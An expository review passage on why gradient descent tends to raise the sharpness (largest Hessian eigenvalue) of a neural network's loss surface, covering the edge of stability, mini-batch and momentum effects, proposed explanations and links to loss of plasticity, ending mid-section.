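# Gradient descent's bias toward a sharper loss surface, compared with a random walk in parameter space

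## Loss surfaces, sharpness and plasticity

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Almost all training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a short step in the direction where the loss falls fastest. The loss surface around the parameters may be gently or steeply curved, and since about 2018 researchers have found that its curvature tends to rise during training, which they call progressive sharpening. Steep curvature limits how large a step training can take. It may also slow a network down when it has to learn something new, and networks that have trained for a long time on changing data often do learn new things badly. Following the gradient may cause the rise in curvature, or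 almost any movement away from a fresh network's starting parameters might do the same. Researchers can test this by moving a second network's parameters at random and comparing the curvature.

### Parameters, loss and steps

Each setting θ of a model's d parameters is a point in d-dimensional space. The training loss L(θ) gives each point a height, and these heights form the loss surface, or loss landscape. With two parameters, this is a surface with hills and valleys over a flat map. With millions, the picture is only an aid to intuition, but the mathematics is the same.

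The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes at a point, one per parameter. It points uphill, so gradient descent subtracts it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The step size η is also called the learning rate. Each step moves the parameters a distance of η times the length of the gradient, so steps are longer where the loss surface is steeper. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent, which is far more common in practice, estimates it from a small random batch at each step. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients.

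### The Hessian and sharpness

The gradient gives the slope of the loss surface at a point, and the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how quickly that slope changes nearby. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the surface in the corresponding direction.

For example, the two-parameter loss L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²) has slope 20x in the x direction and slope y in the y direction. Its Hessian is therefore diagonal, with entries 20 and 1, which are also its eigenvalues. The surface is a long, narrow valley with its floor along the y axis. From the lowest point, a move of 0.1 across the valley raises the loss by 0.1, while the same move along the floor raises it by only 0.005. If the valley ran diagonally, the Hessian would have non-zero off-diagonal entries, but its eigenvectors would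 still point across and along the valley, and its eigenvalues would still be 20 and 1.

The Hessian of a real network's loss has as many eigenvalues as the network has parameters, and their sizes differ greatly. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies of the Hessian's spectrum, most of which find a bulk of eigenvalues and a few much larger outliers. The bulk lies near zero, so the surface is almost flat in most directions. Some eigenvalues are negative, which means that the surface curves downward in those directions, but they are much smaller in magnitude than the large outliers.

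Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The word has also had other meanings, many tied to the idea that networks in flat regions perform better on unseen data. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use it only for the largest eigenvalue and do not claim that it is related to generalization. Their usage is wiser because the evidence that flatness improves generalization is mixed.

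The Hessian depends on both the network's parameters and the loss. As Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, new data or targets change the loss surface even when the parameters stay the same. The surface at a network's current parameters may therefore be gently curved for the task it has just learned but sharply curved for the next. To study the next task's surface, researchers use a probe loss with arbitrary new targets and measure its curvature at the network's current parameters.

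### Why sharpness limits the step size

The link between curvature and step size comes from the simplest possible case, a single parameter x with loss λx²/2. The curvature is λ everywhere and the minimum is at zero. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Each step multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps xₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗx₀. If ηλ is below 1, x shrinks smoothly toward zero. If ηλ is exactly 1, a single step lands on the minimum. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than it started, so x converges with alternating sign. If ηλ is above 2, or equivalently λ > 2/η, each step lands farther away than it started, which makes the next gradient and overshoot larger, and x diverges.

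Cohen and colleagues illustrate the curvature limit 2/η with a valley whose curvatures are 20 and 1. With a step size η of 0.09, the limit is about 22.2, just above the larger curvature. Each step multiplies the displacement across the valley by −0.8, leaving about 11% of it after ten steps. With a step size of 0.11, the limit falls to about 18.2. The factor becomes −1.2, and the displacement grows more than sixfold in ten steps. Gradient descent converges along the valley floor, where the curvature is 1, with either step size, but at 0.11 the divergence across the valley makes the whole run diverge.

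The same reasoning applies in any number of dimensions. In coordinates that follow the eigenvectors, each coordinate evolves separately, so gradient descent on a quadratic diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. This is why the largest eigenvalue has its own name, the sharpness. Momentum, a common variant that carries over part of the previous step, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η in its standard (Polyak) form, where β is the momentum parameter. At the usual setting of β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η.

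High sharpness can slow training even when nothing diverges, because one steep direction limits the step size and so slows progress in all the shallow ones. On the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, the step size must stay below 0.1, and near that limit the distance along the floor halves in about seven steps. If the larger curvature rises to 2,000 and the other stays at 1, the step size must stay below 0.001, and halving the distance takes about 700 steps. If every curvature rose a hundredfold together, a step size a hundred times smaller would restore the old pace, so only the ratio between curvatures matters when the step size can be retuned. For a network that must keep its current step size, the absolute sharpness matters too.

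These results are exact for quadratic surfaces, but a network's loss surface is not quadratic. Near any point, we can approximate it by the quadratic with the same slope and Hessian, and the limit then describes what gradient descent would do on that quadratic. How long the approximation stays accurate has to be measured. It fails where curvature is negative. If λ is below zero, the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 for every positive step size, so the quadratic predicts divergence however small the steps. In runs that trained language models of up to 787 million parameters, Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic always predicted divergence for this reason, although the real training stayed stable.

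Measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation. The Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters has 100 trillion entries, so instead of writing it out, researchers find its top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, sometimes hundreds of times. According to Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, most studies have therefore stopped at networks of around that size. They instead use the 2/η rule to estimate curvature from a step size. They search for the smallest step size ηc at which one more training step would raise the loss, and report 2/ηc as the "critical sharpness". This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and works on models with 7 billion parameters. However, it measures curvature only along the direction of the training step. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic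 surface, that is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues and never more than the largest.

### Plasticity

In the broad sense, plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things. It differs from capacity. A network with a billion parameters may be able to represent a vast range of functions and still be untrainable, because its internal units have saturated and pass on no gradient. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, give a definition that takes the training procedure into account:

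P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ*)], where θₜ* = O(θₜ, ℓ)

Here ℓ is a loss drawn at random from a distribution of learning problems. O is an optimizer that starts from the current parameters θₜ and, after a fixed number of steps, returns new parameters θₜ*, which need not be optimal. E is the average over draws of ℓ, and b is a baseline, for instance the variance of the targets, which is the loss of a network that always outputs their mean. Suppose b is 1 and a fresh network reaches a loss of 0.1 within the fixed number of steps. Its plasticity is then 0.9. If the same network, after long training on something else, only reaches 0.4, its plasticity is 0.6. The change in plasticity, P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), is −0.3, and it doesn't depend on b because b cancels in the subtraction.

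Lyle and colleagues pause training, copy the parameters and train the copy for 2,000 steps on new targets with the same optimizer. They repeat this for ten random target functions, then resume the original training. To make each target function, they multiply the output of a second, freshly initialized network by 100,000 and take the sine. Tiny differences between inputs then move the target across its whole range, so there is effectively no pattern to exploit. They also shift the targets to match the network's current average output, because a fresh network, whose outputs start near zero, would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

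Using arbitrary targets is defensible when nobody knows what the next task will be, but the resulting number may not reflect how well a network learns related tasks, where earlier training can help. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify images, adding five classes at a time. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch on the same classes. It fell behind only after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

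Other definitions can rank networks differently. Lewandowski and colleagues measure the error at the end of each task in a sequence of equally hard tasks, and say that plasticity is lost when this error rises over the sequence. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the initial loss that a network removes in k gradient steps. By this measure, a network whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 is more trainable than one whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1, because it removes four fifths of its loss rather than half. Under the definition of Lyle and colleagues, the first network is less plastic because its final loss is higher.

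Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on old tasks after training on new ones. Either can occur without the other. A network whose parameters never change can't learn but forgets nothing, and restarting from fresh parameters before every task keeps a network fully plastic even though it forgets everything. To measure plasticity separately from forgetting, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of two-way image classifications, such as cats against houses, and tested it on each pair right after it had trained on that pair. Early in the series, it classified up to 88% of test images correctly, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. Forgetting cannot explain the decline because no old task came back.

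Failing to fit new training data is different from fitting it but doing poorly on unseen data, such as the test images in that experiment. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) gives an example of the second failure. An 18-layer image classifier trained on half of a dataset, then on all of it, was compared with one trained on all the data from the start. Both fitted the training data equally well, but on held-out images the first scored 51.7% and the second 56.2%. With Adam, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. Remedies for one failure need not help with the other. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested, in a harder version of this set-up, four methods designed to keep networks trainable. All four made training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen data. The definition of Lyle and colleagues uses no held-out data and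 measures the ability to fit, which is where one would expect curvature to matter most directly.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters also lose plasticity, measured by how well they could still learn from Vietnamese text held out from their training. Bigger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Models lost plasticity even when the mix of training data stayed constant.

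### Why compare with a random walk

A random walk in parameter space moves the parameters in a new random direction at each step, regardless of the loss. One way to generate a step is to draw an independent random number for every parameter from a bell curve centered on zero, then rescale the numbers to give the step the desired length. In a network with a million parameters, the step is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. On average, only a millionth of its squared length lies along the gradient, and the same fraction lies along the direction of greatest curvature.

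A newly initialized network is an unusual point in parameter space, because researchers have spent decades tuning the distributions of initial parameters so that gradient descent works well from there. Any move away from such a start might make a network harder to train, in which case gradient descent does harm only because it moves the parameters. The direction of the gradient might also add harm, by leading toward places where the loss surface is worse for learning new targets. Studying trained networks alone cannot separate these explanations, since those networks have both left their starting point and followed the gradient. Lyle and colleagues therefore ran gradient descent and a random walk from the same initial parameters, with steps of equal length, so that only the direction of each step differed.

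If a network loses plasticity simply because its parameters move, the natural remedy is to keep them near their initial values or periodically return them there. If the gradient's direction also contributes, there is reason to change the optimizer, or to redesign the network so that following the gradient leads to less sharply curved regions of the loss surface.

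## Sharpness found to rise during training on one task

Classical optimization theory starts from the assumption that sharpness has a ceiling, a number M that it exceeds nowhere on the loss surface. One step of gradient descent then always satisfies

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

where the last factor is the squared length of the gradient. If the step size η is below 2/M, the term in parentheses is positive, and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/M, which is the basis of an old rule of thumb that the best step size is 1 divided by the current sharpness. On this view the surface comes first, and whoever trains the model picks a step size to suit it. In neural networks the dependence also runs the other way: the step size influences how sharp the surface becomes along the path of training. *How Edge of Stability Hinders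 SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026) describes this as a departure from the classical theory.

### First observations with mini-batches

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tracked the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of two image classifiers during stochastic gradient descent. The training data came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a step size of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, all ten eigenvalues grew over the first few passes through the data, peaked, and then slowly declined. With larger steps or smaller batches, they peaked earlier and at lower values. The eigenvalues of a small language model followed the same pattern.

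They also measured how closely the mini-batch gradient aligned with the five directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The average cosine reached 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the network and step size. At a cosine of 0.2, 4% of a step's squared length lies along a given direction, compared with an expected one millionth for a random step in a network with a million parameters.

Two years later, *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) proposed a rule for where sharpness should peak. In its simplified model, sharpness keeps rising as long as training is stable along the sharpest direction. The break-even point is where stability first fails. In full-batch training, it comes when sharpness reaches 2/η. With mini-batches it comes earlier, because differences in curvature between examples add to the instability.

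In the 2020 mini-batch experiments, the sharpness of a small convolutional network peaked at 26.27 with a step size η of 0.1, where 2/η is 20, and at 211.17 with a step size of 0.01, where 2/η is 200. The model thus roughly predicts how peak sharpness depends on step size, but not its exact level, since mini-batch noise should have kept both peaks below 2/η. Its clean prediction was for full-batch training, which these experiments did not include.

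### Full-batch training and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues ran the full-batch experiments, and their basic example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared loss and a step size of 2/600, the network's sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. They chose a step size small enough that sharpness would never reach the limit of 600.

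At a step size of 0.01, the limit of 2/η is 200, and sharpness reached it partway through training. On a quadratic surface, the run would then have diverged. The real run behaved similarly at first, with the parameters swinging back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But instead of diverging, the loss kept falling overall, with frequent short rises, while sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

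They also tested how well the quadratic approximation from the classical theory describes a real network. At several points in training, they switched from the real loss to its quadratic approximation around the current parameters. Before training reached the edge of stability, the two loss curves almost coincided. At the edge, the loss on the quadratic soon diverged while the real loss kept falling.

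Changing the step size during training gave good evidence that the step size had been holding sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained the network with a step size of 2/200 until it settled at the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit.

The rise does not depend on large steps. Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow numerically and found that, for many networks, gradient descent with step size η stays close to the same path until sharpness reaches 2/η. Until they reach that threshold, runs with different step sizes trace the same sharpness curve when plotted against training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). A larger step size moves the network along the path faster and makes it leave the path sooner.

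Under gradient flow, which has no step size to limit sharpness, the sharpness of a VGG network (a standard image classifier) trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. To keep sharpness below the classical stability limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a step size under about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps, about one-fiftieth as many.

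Cohen and colleagues tested the old rule of thumb by resetting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step. Progressive sharpening kept shrinking the steps, so the run trained more slowly than one that kept its initial step size throughout, even though the loss in the fixed-step run often rose.

Cohen and colleagues repeated the main experiment on eleven network designs, each with both squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also tried a small transformer language model and networks without nonlinearity. In these tests too, sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. With momentum, it settled at the limit that applies to gradient descent with momentum.

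### What makes the rise larger or smaller

Gradient flow gives the clearest measure of how much a network sharpens, because it has no step size to limit the rise. Using it, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose more when they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10 or increased the network's depth from one to four hidden layers. Shallow networks and networks trained on small or easy datasets can sharpen so little that step sizes below the classical limit remain practical. An experiment on a toy problem may therefore miss most of the effect.

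Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, confirmed the effects of dataset size and depth and proposed a measure of "dataset difficulty" that helps to account for the first. They decompose the inputs into independent directions, where σᵢ is the strength of the data in direction i and dᵢ is the part of the targets that a model must fit using that direction. The difficulty is

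Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Q is the squared length of the smallest weight vector with which a linear model fits the data exactly. Take two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), both with target 1. The linear model needs weights of 1 and 10, so Q is 1 + 100 = 101. Almost all of this total comes from the second input, which is small and so needs a large weight to reach the target. In subsets of two image datasets and one speech dataset, Q grew with the number of examples. Yoo and colleagues used Q to bound the final sharpness of a linear network with one unit per layer, and found that Q also helps predict sharpening in larger nonlinear networks.

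The evidence on width is less consistent. Under the NTK parameterization, one way of scaling a network's parameters, the Hessian provably hardly changes during training as the layers become infinitely wide. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer using cross-entropy, and the wider ones sharpened less under both this scaling and the standard one. With squared loss, however, Yoo and colleagues found that the trend may not hold, and they left width out of their list of key factors. Their finding is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the infinite-width limit.

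Sharpness also depends on batch size. When Cohen and colleagues trained their basic network with large batches, sharpness rose to 2/η, much as in full-batch training. Smaller batches kept it lower, and with batches of eight and cross-entropy loss, sharpness fell through most of training. Larger steps also reduce sharpening in stochastic gradient descent, and Yoo and colleagues saw this most clearly when batches were small.

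### The late fall under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, sharpness usually falls near the end of training, even under gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss function. Consider a network that chooses between two classes. It outputs a score h, which a fixed formula converts into a probability p for the correct class. One example's contribution to the Hessian is then approximately

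p(1 − p) ∇h ∇hᵀ

where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. A second term involves the curvature of the score itself, but it is usually much smaller.

The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature of the loss with respect to the score. It is 0.25 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it gives it 99%. Once a network classifies most examples correctly, scaling up its final layer is enough to lower the loss further, because this makes every correct prediction more confident. The factor then shrinks toward zero, and sharpness falls with it. With squared loss the corresponding factor is always 1, so sharpness doesn't fall in this way.

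Cohen and colleagues checked this by computing the largest eigenvalue without the damping factor. It kept rising to the end of training, while the sharpness of the actual loss fell. The network's outputs had therefore become more sensitive to changes in its parameters. A squared loss has no damping factor, so it would not hide this increase at the same parameters. The fall in sharpness in the run with batches of eight needs another explanation, because it began when training accuracy was only 66%, well before most predictions could have become confident.

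### Softening, sharpening and the edge

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested whether sharpness rises in every run, as the word "progressive" suggests. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent with nine variants that combine current and past gradients in different ways, using a much denser sweep of step sizes that started at 10⁻⁷. They trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images and 200,000 steps per run. Every optimizer started from the same initial parameters.

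To compare the optimizers, Lee and Lee multiplied each step size by the total weight that the optimizer eventually gives to a single gradient. For standard momentum with β = 0.9, this total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Plotted against the resulting effective step size, the curves of final sharpness for all ten optimizers nearly coincided until close to the edge. Each curve had three parts:

| Regime | Effective step size in the fully connected network | Result after 200,000 steps |
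|---|---|---|
| Softening | Below about 0.00005 | Sharpness has fallen from its initial value; the loss has barely changed |
| Sharpening | From there to the edge, which plain gradient descent reaches at 0.003 and momentum of 0.9 at 0.05 | Final sharpness grows with the step size; the loss falls much more |
| Edge | Above that | Sharpness is inversely proportional to the step size |

Lee and Lee conclude that sharpening "does not always take place". The softening regime is weak evidence for this, because all runs had the same number of steps, so those with smaller step sizes covered less training time. 200,000 steps cover a training time of 10 at an effective step size of 0.00005, but only 0.2 at 0.000001. When Lee and Lee plotted sharpness against training time, the curves for small step sizes almost overlapped, and sharpness in longer runs also dipped before it rose. So the softening runs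 appear to have ended during the early dip that Cohen and colleagues had already seen, and many of them would probably have sharpened with enough extra steps.

At the other end of the sweep, some step sizes were so large that the stability limit lay below the network's initial sharpness, so sharpness had to fall for training to settle. This does not contradict the original claim either, since Cohen and colleagues said that sharpness tends to rise while it is below the limit. The sweep does show that a trained network is not always sharper than an untrained one. Whether it is depends on how long training lasts and whether the step size leaves room for sharpness to rise.

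Cohen and colleagues themselves found a better counterexample when they trained a convolutional network with squared loss and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch. Under gradient flow, the network's sharpness started high, dropped steeply and never returned to its initial value. Neither a short run nor a large step size can explain this.

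The agreement between optimizers in the sweep suggests that the surface and the starting point largely determine the rise in sharpness, while the optimizer determines where it stops. But all ten optimizers follow the gradient or a running combination of gradients, so the sweep doesn't show what random steps would do. Lee and Lee also excluded adaptive optimizers such as Adam. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) reports that other studies have found similar edge behavior with adaptive optimizers, and that regularization may change the level at which sharpness settles.

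### Where sharpness settles with mini-batches and momentum

In mini-batch training, each step responds to the loss on one batch, so the curvature of that batch's loss matters for stability. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore use a measure called Batch Sharpness:

BS(θ) = E[gᵀHg / ‖g‖²]

g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a single batch, and E is the average over batches. The fraction is the curvature of the batch's loss along its gradient. With plain stochastic gradient descent, Batch Sharpness rises and settles near 2/η, even when the sharpness of the full training loss stays well below that value.

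With large batches, momentum raised the level where Batch Sharpness settled to about 2(1 + β)/η, the same limit as in full-batch training. With small batches, it lowered the level to about 2(1 − β)/η. For a step size η of 0.004 and momentum β of 0.9, these levels are 950 and 50, compared with 500 without momentum. The small batches had up to 16 images, from a training set of 8,000, and a wide range of intermediate batch sizes gave levels in between.

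A one-parameter model shows how the reversal can arise. If a is the average curvature and σ² is its variance between batches, the largest stable step size satisfies

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

With very large batches, σ² is close to zero, so only the first term remains and more momentum allows larger steps. With small batches, the second term dominates. It grows as β approaches 1 because momentum accumulates the noise of many batches, so more momentum requires smaller steps or a flatter surface.

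To check that these levels were stability limits, Andreyev and colleagues changed the settings during training. In one run with batches of 16, they raised β from 0.9 to 0.95 at step 75,000. The loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness settled at a lower level. Raising the step size or reducing the batch size had the same effect, while changes in the opposite direction started Batch Sharpness rising again. Changing the batch size leaves the full training loss and its sharpness unchanged, so the spike that followed must have come from the curvature of the loss on individual batches. The experiments covered two image datasets and networks no larger than an 18-layer classifier, all with squared loss.

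Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the sharpness of the full training loss under plain stochastic gradient descent. It settles at approximately

2/η − ηcσ²/(4α)

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, α is the rate at which following the full gradient raises sharpness, and c is the strength of the effect that pushes sharpness back down at the edge. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the noise variance, which doubles the gap below 2/η if α and c stay the same. The formula agreed with measurements on several kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10.

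In Liao and colleagues' analysis, noise doesn't change the average rate of sharpening before the edge and only lowers the level at which sharpness stops rising. However, they take α from the network's loss surface and do not derive why it should be positive.

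## Explanations of why gradient descent raises sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, defined the rate α that Liao and colleagues later used:

α(θ) = −⟨∇L(θ), ∇S(θ)⟩

S(θ) is the sharpness at θ, and ∇S(θ) points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters by −η∇L(θ), so a small step changes sharpness by about ηα, where α is the inner product ⟨−∇L(θ), ∇S(θ)⟩. Sharpness rises when α is positive, meaning that moving downhill on the loss surface also leads toward higher curvature.

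Gradient descent does not by itself make α positive. On a quadratic surface the Hessian is the same everywhere, so ∇S and α are both zero. Damian and colleagues show that ∇S depends on the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how curvature changes from place to place. They assume that α is positive because it is positive in experiments, and they note that this holds only for particular losses, such as those of neural networks. There are exceptions even among networks. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that in adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, sharpness rises at first and then oscillates with a downward trend. An explanation of progressive sharpening must therefore include some property of how networks compute their outputs that usually makes α positive.

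### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product. With a target y, the loss is

L = (ab − y)²/2

Its Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − y in both other places. If the weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, and the two eigenvectors stay fixed. One points along the path of training, where both weights grow together, and has curvature 3a² − y. The other points across the path, where one weight grows as the other shrinks, and has curvature y − a². Sharpness is whichever is larger. For y = 1 and a start at a = b = 0.1, training passes through these points:

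| a = b | Output ab | Curvature along the path | Curvature across the path | Sharpness | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.38 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Sharpness falls by half and then rises fourfold. The Hessian is the sum of two parts, and each explains one of these changes. The first part is proportional to the error, ab − y, and supplies nearly all of the initial sharpness. It vanishes as the network fits the target, which causes the fall. The second part measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, a² + b², grows from 0.02 to 2, which causes the rise.

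The output changes with a at a rate of b, and with b at a rate of a. At the start, adding 0.01 to one weight changes the output by 0.001. At the solution, the same change moves the output by 0.01, ten times as far. Because the loss squares the error, the curvature from this source is a hundred times as large. Two small weights cannot have a product of 1, so fitting the target requires larger weights, which make the output more sensitive to changes in either one.

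The sign of α also depends on the starting point. From a = b = 2, where the output of 4 is far too large, training shrinks the weights and sharpness falls from 11 to 2. Standard initial weights are small enough that networks usually start with outputs that are too small, so training increases the weights and sharpness rises.

The start also determines which solution training finds. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate −(ab − y)b and b at the rate −(ab − y)a. Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2(ab − y)ab, and their difference stays constant:

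C = a² − b²

At any solution, where ab = y, the Hessian's eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the sharpness there is

S = √(C² + 4y²)

With y = 1, a balanced start (C = 0) leads to a sharpness of 2, and a start with C = 3 leads to 3.61. *Product-Stability* (2026) points out that losses that depend only on the product of two weights have arbitrarily sharp minima. In this example, these minima are the solutions with one very large and one very small weight.

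Any method that fits the target must end with a sharpness of at least 2, but a method that never fits it need not raise sharpness at all. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue for distinguishing the sharpness that every solution to a problem must have from the extra sharpness that the training algorithm selects. In the balanced run, the entire rise from 0.99 to 2 is of the first kind, so it would be misleading to call it a preference of gradient descent.

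### The norm of the output layer

*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022) extends the idea of growing weights to ordinary networks. The network's output is f(x) = Aᵀh(x), where h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute and A holds the weights of the output layer. Any change in an earlier layer reaches the output through A, so if A doubles while the features stay the same, the output becomes twice as sensitive to the earlier layers, and their contribution to the curvature quadruples.

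For squared loss averaged over n examples, gradient flow changes the size of A according to a simple formula:

d‖A‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)fᵢ

An example with target 1 and output 0.3 contributes −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 to the sum, which makes A grow. If the output overshoots to 1.3, the contribution is +0.39, and A shrinks. A network whose outputs start near zero and approach their targets from below therefore increases ‖A‖ while it is fitting the data. In the two-weight example, a² grows for the same reason.

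Li and colleagues found that ‖A‖² and sharpness moved in the same direction at most training steps in two-layer linear networks, deeper fully connected networks and an 18-layer image classifier. They also proved that, in a two-layer linear network, sharpness rises at every step until the error is small or the sharpness exceeds 1/η, half the stability limit. The proof assumes a very wide network and data with one dominant direction. It shows that sharpness rises but not by how much, and the rise could be tiny because the Hessian barely changes in very wide networks.

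The correlation between the output layer's norm and sharpness does not hold over longer periods. In some runs ‖A‖² kept growing while sharpness only oscillated around 2/η, and Li and colleagues concede that the other layers must matter too. The norm is better evidence about the early rise in sharpness than about its behavior after it reaches 2/η.

### Examples with opposing signals

A larger output layer raises sensitivity to everything the earlier layers pass on, including features that don't help with the task. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) argue in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* that a small number of training examples turn this sensitivity into high sharpness. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, tracked the loss on every image, and picked out the images whose loss changed most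 at each step. These images fell into pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but needed opposite responses to it, such as airplanes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky.

Early in training, the network has no features subtle enough to tell a bird from a plane, so using the sky as a cue is the fastest way to lower the loss. Its predictions for sky images are a compromise between those that show planes and those that show something else. As training goes on, the network amplifies its useful signals, including its response to the sky. A small parameter change that pushes predictions for sky images toward "plane" then greatly raises the loss on those without planes, and the opposite change greatly raises the loss on those with planes. The loss therefore curves steeply in this direction, even though most images have no sky and are hardly affected.

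Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this account by passing a plain sky-colored image through the network during training. The size of the network's internal features for this image grew rapidly, and then the predicted class swung between plane and other classes from step to step. The features then slowly shrank. In a second network, trained with a step size small enough to approximate gradient flow, the features kept growing and the prediction did not oscillate. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that images in the opposing groups had far larger gradients and curvature than random training images. In the 18-layer classifier, almost all the curvature in the sharpest direction soon lay in the first layer. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the output layer's weights contributed much less to sharpness than the layers before it.

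A simple two-layer linear network makes the argument exact. A single output weight multiplies both an ordinary input and a strong opposing feature that appears in a few examples. If κ is the feature's strength, sharpness starts between κ and 3κ and drops exponentially as the network learns to ignore the feature, which is the best response to it. The output weight then grows to fit the ordinary input, and sharpness rises to at least ⅝‖β‖κ, where ‖β‖ is the size of the weights that the ordinary input requires. The theorem assumes that ‖β‖ exceeds 24/5, so the final sharpness is above 3κ, the upper bound on the initial sharpness.

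Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, reduce this to three weights and follow gradient descent with large steps through the whole of training. One input, with variance λ₁ of at least 100, is irrelevant to the target. The other, with a small variance λ₂, determines it completely:

L = ½λ₁(wp)² + ½λ₂(wq − 1)²

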